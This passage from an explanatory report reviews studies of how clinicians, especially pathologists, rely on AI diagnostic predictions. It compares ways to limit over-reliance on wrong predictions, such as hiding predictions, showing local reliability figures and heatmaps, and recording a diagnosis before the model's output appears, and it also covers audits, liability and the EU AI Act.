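Giacchetta and colleagues tested this approach on data from people sorting real emails from fraudulent ones. Participants were right 79% of the time without a model's label and 76% with it. A policy that showed the label only where it was likely to help raised accuracy to about 81%. A simpler policy, which showed labels for the most uncertain cases first, never did better than showing none. A pathology laboratory that hid low-confidence predictions would be doing the reverse, so the study doesn't test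 that practice directly. But the researchers' explanation applies to both, because uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not whether the label will help.

A compromise is to hide the model's predicted class but still highlight a region for the pathologist to inspect. This would work well if the model had found the suspicious cells but misclassified them. If it had missed them, the highlight would direct her to the wrong part of the slide. Marks without a diagnosis can mislead, as false marks misled the residents in the aneurysm experiment.

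### Showing more than one class

If the screen shows the model's two leading classes, the pathologist can see which diagnoses the model is uncertain between, and a margin of 7% alone doesn't show that. This would help most when the two are high-grade dysplasia and carcinoma, because both would appear on the screen.

They would probably have helped less with the worst errors in the French study, because the laryngeal model is unlikely to rank carcinoma second when it predicts low-grade dysplasia. The display could even encourage compromises like Reader 7's. That reader missed a carcinoma by settling on high-grade dysplasia, which would have looked more plausible on a screen offering "low-grade or high-grade dysplasia".

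A prediction set can include carcinoma even when the model ranks it third. The best evidence that people can use such sets comes from experiments in which participants sorted everyday photographs with added visual noise into 16 categories. In the data that Giacchetta and colleagues used, people were right about 77% of the time without help and 85% with sets designed to contain the correct category 95% of the time, but the two figures come from separate experiments with different participants. The researchers' own study allows a fairer comparison because it randomly assigned people to have sets available for at most 6 or at most 14 of 20 photographs. Accuracy was 74% in the first group and 83% in the second.

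This method suits a task with sixteen categories unusually well, because a set of three labels rules out 13 of them. On a laryngeal slide, with four possible categories, a set of three rules out only one. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a lung tumour is primary or metastatic, the set contains either one label, which is an ordinary prediction, or both, which is equivalent to marking the case "uncertain".

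Participants in the photograph study chose a category from the displayed set more than 90% of the time. A set that omits carcinoma could therefore mislead a pathologist much as a single wrong label does. A separate cut-off for including carcinoma in the set would reduce that risk, but carcinoma would then also be listed for many benign slides, and pathologists might start to ignore it.

### How the model did on similar cases

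Instead of a confidence score, the screen could show how often the model was right on similar past cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared this display with others in an experiment with 272 US adults recruited online. The participants read a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year.

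One group worked without a model. The other four groups saw a model's answer, either by itself or with information about the model's reliability. After ten practice cases, everyone judged 40 people and learned after each answer whether it was right.

| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after being told that the model is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
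| Prediction and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Knowing the model's overall accuracy made little difference, perhaps because the same 80% applied to every case and so couldn't help people decide which predictions to doubt. The local figure helped no more than an ordinary confidence score. People who saw it did only 2.5 points better than those who saw the prediction alone, a gap of about one and a half standard errors, so the difference could be chance.

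The most important cases for pathology are those in which the model is wrong. It was wrong about eight of the 40 people, and the researchers chose these cases so that the displayed figure was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Their regression gives the change in the odds that a participant followed the wrong answer, compared with seeing the prediction alone. For readability, the table assumes a participant who follows the wrong answer 70% of the time when shown only the prediction.

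| Wrong prediction | Confidence score shown | Local accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed figure low | 59% | 56% |
| Displayed figure high | 87% | 81% |

Both displays made people less likely to follow the model when the figure was low and more likely to follow it when the figure was high. All four changes were statistically significant, but the differences between the two displays were not.

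*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article that applies the experiment to doctors, gives a more favourable account. Its abstract states that local reliability was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results support this only in the weak sense that the local reliability figure may have done less harm than the confidence score. It still made people more likely to accept those errors than the prediction alone did.

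The experiment also left out the cases where local reliability should be most useful. Behzad and colleagues selected people for whom the confidence score and the local figure were both above 80% or both below it. In a hospital, one could be high and the other low. The model might give a slanting section a score of 95% although it had often been wrong on such sections before, and only the local figure would warn of this. The experiment can't show how people respond when the two figures conflict.

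A pathology laboratory would first have to decide which slides count as similar. Matching them by predicted class and kind of cut would be a sensible start, but the groups would soon become small. If the model was right on 14 of 20 similar slides, its true accuracy could be from about 46% to 88%. It would also help to show what the other six slides turned out to be, because carcinomas would be much more worrying than normal tissue.

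Pathologists may not respond to reliability figures as the online participants did. Those participants learned the right answer within seconds, so they could work out how much to trust the display. A pathologist may learn that she missed a cancer only months later, or never. The prostate cancer review cites a small study in which pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy.

### Heatmaps and other explanations

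Wrong predictions misled pathologists in the laryngeal and liver studies, even though all the readers had a heatmap available in the assisted session. Heatmaps are therefore not sufficient protection. They may still help a little, but the studies can't show whether they do, because neither included a group that saw the same predictions without a heatmap.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested explanations more directly in mammography. Radiologists often consulted the heatmap, frequently before looking at the AI's suggestion, but made little use of numerical explanations. They had a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis when the suggestion was right and a 72% chance of an incorrect one when it was wrong. Error did not differ significantly among the experimental groups, with or without explanations.

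On a badly cut slide, a heatmap can highlight the right area without revealing that the model has misclassified the cells there. If the red area covers the ambiguous cells, the pathologist will look there and find tissue that could pass for low-grade dysplasia.

Later work on heatmaps has not been much more encouraging. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 student and qualified radiographers X-rays of arms and hands, first with a heatmap and then with a diagnosis and a percentage confidence. The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not on the nine of 21 examinations where the AI was wrong. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods improved clinicians'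 opinions of the software more clearly than their decisions, though the reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile.

Explanations based on examples or familiar medical concepts look more promising in that review. For example, the screen might show a pathologist two past slides that resemble the current one, with their reference diagnoses. She could then compare the cells herself, which a percentage doesn't allow. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier experiments with non-experts in which examples improved performance but the other kinds of explanation, including highlighting the influential parts of the input, did not.

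Dermatologists also did slightly better with explanations designed for their specialty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists assessed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with an AI system that gave none, or roughly one more correct diagnosis in 36. An average gain of this size could come entirely from cases where the AI was right, so it doesn't show that the explanations protect against wrong predictions.

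*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a genetics study, offers tentative evidence of such protection. When users saw an explanation with the tool's prediction, they lost more confidence if the prediction was wrong (a change of −0.154, against −0.056 without an explanation) and gained more if it was correct. The standard errors were large, and the researchers say they would need more participants to confirm the pattern.

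Written explanations can have the opposite effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. People's accuracy did not improve significantly, but their average confidence when they were wrong rose from 3.46 to 3.90. Most of the rise came from the underlying information, and the written text added little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used reasoning puzzles, participants who read such explanations recovered from 16.2% of the model's errors, while those who saw a probability recovered from 37.5%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

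A plain score may therefore be more useful than many explanations of the prediction. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked people to judge whether a model had classified a picture correctly, and they did this best when they saw confidence scores. The other methods differed little. In the blood-cell experiment described earlier, participants saw explanations of the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction, but even these sometimes made a wrong answer more convincing.

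### Which changes have the best evidence

None of these experiments compared two versions of a screen by testing them on pathologists. The ranking below is based on how directly each change has been tested, with most weight on randomised comparisons and on responses to wrong predictions.

| Rank | Change | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiding predictions | 259 hospital clinicians | Fewer unnecessary treatments than with wrong predictions, but no fewer missed ones |
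| 2 | Local reliability | 272 online participants judging incomes | Less over-reliance when the figure was low, more when it was high |
| 3 | Explanations | Radiologists, dermatologists and others | Little sign that heatmaps prevent errors; examples look more promising |
| 4 | Prediction sets | Online participants sorting photographs | Higher accuracy, but with far more categories than most slides have |
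| 5 | Pop-up | A related experiment on allocating time | No direct test |

Explanations have the most studies, including several with doctors who read images, but they rank third because the results conflict and many studies measured opinions instead of decisions. Hiding predictions ranks first for the quality of its test, not for its benefits. A laboratory that mainly fears missed carcinomas has reason to hesitate before adopting it, because the clinicians in that test missed just as many patients who needed treatment.

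## Changing the order of reading and who reads

A laboratory can also change when the pathologist sees the model's prediction, or which pathologist reads the slide. If she has to record a diagnosis before the prediction appears, there will be a record if she then abandons a correct one.

### Diagnosis first, prediction second

For the hoarse man's biopsy, the new order might work like this:

1. The pathologist reads the slide without the model and enters "invasive carcinoma".
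2. The software saves her entry and then shows its prediction, low-grade dysplasia.
3. Because the two differ, she has to look at the slide again before she can sign the report.
4. If she is still in doubt, she orders something that could settle the question. For a lung tumour, this might be an immunostain. For the larynx, it would be another section of the tissue.
5. If the doubt remains, a colleague reads the slide without seeing either answer.

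Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends the first two steps to pathologists, reasoning that people examine advice more critically after committing to an answer. He calls this idea plausible but cites no test of it. He is the chief medical officer of a company that develops AI software for pathology.

Breast screening already has something like the last step. Two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently, and disagreements go to arbitration (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*). An ophthalmology study, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, replaced one of the two human readers with an AI system. This greatly reduced human reading, and diagnostic performance was comparable in selected settings. But it saves work only where two people would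 otherwise read every case, because arbitration adds work if one pathologist normally reads each biopsy.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

The most detailed test of reading order here is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight gave a first answer before seeing it and could then change that answer. The accuracy figures in the table cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, because the reference answers for the others were less reliable.

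| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

Radiologists who gave their own answer first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. They did four points better than the others when the AI was wrong, but that difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Over all findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate (90% for those who answered first, 91% for the others).

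The eight radiologists seem to have anchored on their own first answers. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished task takes effort, and they cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision. But the effect of committing to an answer evidently varies, because the clinicians in the voice-recording study also answered first and gave up 23.5% of the correct answers that the model contradicted.

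The radiologists who answered first were also less inclined to consult a colleague when they reported something the AI had not flagged. A laboratory that adopts this order should require a second opinion in such cases, since pathologists who have already committed to a diagnosis may not feel they need one.

Reading order mattered least for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the AI's output from the start and 65% of the time if they had first answered without it. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers think the radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent ones. If pathologists do the same with a possible cancer, having them answer before seeing the AI's output would help least where mistakes are most serious.

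The equal reading times are encouraging but uncertain, because reading speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed an extra half-minute per image.

The same paper reviews earlier experiments with lay participants, which had mixed results. Answering first improved predictions slightly in one and made no detectable difference in another. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To trust or to think*, found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice. They were studying cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept a suggestion. Other versions show the AI's advice only on request or after a delay. These measures improved performance but took more time and made people less willing to work with the AI.

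The veterinary radiologists reacted similarly. Those who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Pathologists who resent the extra step could defeat its purpose by entering a hasty first diagnosis to reveal the prediction.

### When to require a second look

In the lung trial, the unassisted pathologist and the model disagreed in at least 16% of reads, and the model was usually right. Second looks would therefore mostly give pathologists a chance to correct their own mistakes.

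Sticking to a first diagnosis could therefore do more harm than good. The pathologists in that trial overturned 12 correct diagnoses and accepted 59% of the predictions that could have corrected their errors. If recording a diagnosis first had saved all 12 correct diagnoses but lowered that acceptance rate by more than 1.5 percentage points, they would have made fewer correct diagnoses overall. With a model this accurate, pathologists who record a diagnosis first would need to properly re-examine the case after seeing the model's prediction.

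A rule based on disagreement also would not trigger another review when the pathologist and the model make the same mistake, as they sometimes did in the lung trial.

With a weaker model, too many slides would need a second look. The French readers disagreed with the laryngeal model on about a third of the slides. A narrower rule would require a colleague's opinion only when a pathologist wants to replace her own diagnosis of carcinoma with a milder one. The laryngeal model contradicted an unassisted carcinoma diagnosis in at most about 70 of 920 reads (8%), and only those where the pathologist wanted to change her diagnosis would have needed a colleague. The rule would still have covered all of the roughly five carcinomas lost this way.

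### Referring the most uncertain slides

A laboratory can also use the model's uncertainty to choose which slides get extra attention. In *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage*, Xu, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this on lung cancers stained for PD-L1, a protein that can protect tumour cells from the immune system. Doctors use the percentage of tumour cells that carry PD-L1, with cut-offs at 1% and 50%, to help decide on immunotherapy.

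Three pathologists scored 154 slides, and their average score served as the reference. Fifteen separately trained versions of the model scored the same slides, and the spread of their estimates measured the model's uncertainty. On the 114 slides not used for training, this uncertainty rose with disagreement among the pathologists (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match) and with the model's error (0.77).

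Part of this correlation is almost automatic. Nearly half of the slides scored below 1%, and pathologists and models have little room to disagree when a slide has hardly any stained cells.

The researchers then marked the 17 most uncertain slides (15%) for referral to a pathologist. The published averages imply that any two pathologists' scores differed by about 15 percentage points on these slides and 5 on the rest. A single specialist's score would therefore be less reliable on the referred slides, and a laboratory might want two specialists to score them.

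Sixteen of the 114 slides had a reference score of at least 50%, and the model wrongly put six of them below that. Four of the six were referred, so two patients could still have missed a treatment option. Eight of the ten high-scoring slides the model had classified correctly were also referred. Since 12 of the 17 referrals were high-scoring slides, a simpler rule that referred heavily stained slides might have done nearly as well.

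Referral didn't help at the lower cut-off. The model wrongly placed 13 slides at 1% or above, and the published figures imply that none of them was among the 17. The method measures uncertainty in percentage points, so it gives little weight to the difference between 0.5% and 2%, which can affect treatment. A separate warning for scores just above 1% marked 21 slides, including seven of the 13, but it was only advisory, and Xu and colleagues had developed its rules on the same group of slides.

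The study used scores that the pathologists had already recorded, so it can't show how they would respond to a referral. A pathologist who knows the model was uncertain might read more carefully, or might be swayed by its estimate anyway.

### Confident errors skip the check

The opposite approach is to skip an additional review for the cases in which the model is most confident. Guo and colleagues examined this in a separate study of 1,357 consecutive patients at Nanfang Hospital, using confidence thresholds set in advance. They calculate that PulmoFoundation could have made an additional review unnecessary for 68.8% of biopsies and 83.0% of frozen sections.

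The positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that were correct, was 1.000 for the biopsies and 0.991 for the frozen sections. Both figures are excellent, but they don't cover negative predictions. If "positive" means malignant, as it usually does, a model could reach 0.991 and still confidently classify some cancers as benign, which are the cases where a patient would most want a second review.

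The researchers also estimate that the laboratory could have deferred 44.5% of immunostain orders by using the model, with a positive predictive value of 0.966. About one positive prediction in 29 would be wrong, and in those cases the laboratory would have deferred the test most likely to reveal the error.

Sending only the slides with the lowest confidence scores to a specialist misses the errors that the model made with high confidence. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 slides, and 35 of these errors are among the 200 slides with the lowest scores. A specialist who reads only those 200 can correct at most 35 errors, because the other 15 are among the 800 slides she doesn't see.

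Unfamiliar slides make this worse, as the skin cancer model's errors at 99.8% confidence showed. The PD-L1 model had a similar problem with small tissue regions from other hospitals. With a familiar stain, it recognised 87% of the regions that had a PD-L1 score of at least 50%, and 92% once the researchers had removed the most uncertain cases. With a stain it had not been trained on, the figures were only 50% and 57%. All 15 versions of the model had learned from the same hospital's slides.

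### Sharing the work among readers

Learning to defer trains a second network to decide, for each image, whether the model or a particular person should make the diagnosis. Because sending every difficult slide to the best specialist may overload her, *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) added limits on each reader's share of the work. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on images of colon tissue that three pathologists had already labelled, and set it to leave about a quarter of them to the model.

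| | Accuracy alone | Share of images, no limits | Share of images, equal workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 82% | 25% | 24% |
| Pathologist 1 | 91% | 17% | 26% |
| Pathologist 2 | 87% | 12% | 23% |
| Pathologist 3 | 99% | 46% | 26% |
| **Accuracy of the whole system** | | **97.4%** | **96.4%** |

Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy small and prefer the equal workloads. A hospital might disagree, because errors rise from about 26 to 37 per 1,000 images, an increase of roughly 40%. But Pathologist 3 might not stay 99% accurate when reading nearly half of the images. The researchers mention a radiologist who misdiagnosed a case on a day when he read 162, while the average was 50. Their experiment couldn't measure fatigue because it reused old labels.

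In this arrangement, the model can't lead a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis if she doesn't see its predictions for the images she receives. But no pathologist reads the images the model diagnoses alone, so its errors on those images reach the patient unless someone else checks.

### Practice on known errors, and audits

Casu also proposes training pathologists on cases where the AI is demonstrably wrong, so that they learn when to be sceptical. The exercise should also include plenty of correct predictions, or pathologists may learn to distrust the model altogether. They need feedback on the correct predictions they reject as well as the wrong ones they follow, because otherwise they will not notice how many correct ones they have rejected.

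Casu gives no evidence that such training works, and none of the reader studies described so far compared trained readers with untrained ones.

His last proposal is to audit disagreements between the pathologist and the model, checking which diagnosis was reported and which was correct. The laboratory needs the pathologist's first diagnosis, the model's prediction and score, the final report, and later evidence such as a repeat biopsy or the surgical specimen. Recording the pathologist's diagnosis before the prediction appears would therefore be useful even if it changed no decisions.

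An audit has to define its rates carefully. The 7% from the tumour-cell experiment is a share of all assisted estimates, although Casu himself describes it as a share of the cases pathologists had initially got right.

Audits of individual pathologists would also be unreliable. At the lung trial's rates, the model would contradict about 13 correct diagnoses a year by a pathologist who reads 2,000 cases, and she would abandon about five of them. One or two difficult slides could make her look careless. A department could learn more by auditing all its pathologists together, especially if it combined several years of results.

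The audit should include a random sample of cases on which the pathologist and the model agreed with high confidence, because a review of disagreements can't find errors that both made. A second pathologist should read these cases without seeing the earlier answers. A small sample would still be weak evidence, since even if 100 such cases contain no error, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

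### Liability and the duty of oversight

Fear of lawsuits may influence how hospitals arrange this work. In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, published by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality that an AI system had detected. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's output, about 75% of the jurors found that he had breached his duty of care. When he had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 53% did.

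If about half of the jurors considered each version, this gap is roughly four standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may see two reads as deliberate judgment and a single read as passive deference to the machine. Michael Bruno, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that liability risk could hold back investment in medical AI and affect the quality of care.

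The radiologist in this scenario had failed to act on correct advice. AJMC (2026), a health-care journal, notes that it is unknown whether a second read would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. The AI has made this error when a pathologist abandons a correct cancer diagnosis to agree with it. The saved record of her first diagnosis could then hurt her in court, because it would prove that she had recognised the carcinoma before she reported something harmless. If pathologists expect jurors to hold this against them, they may become reluctant to change any first diagnosis, including the wrong ones.

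Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and override their output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The article doesn't require a hospital to record the pathologist's diagnosis before showing the AI's output or to have a colleague review disagreements, and awareness alone may not reduce over-reliance much.

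The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, so it should apply to most diagnostic pathology software.
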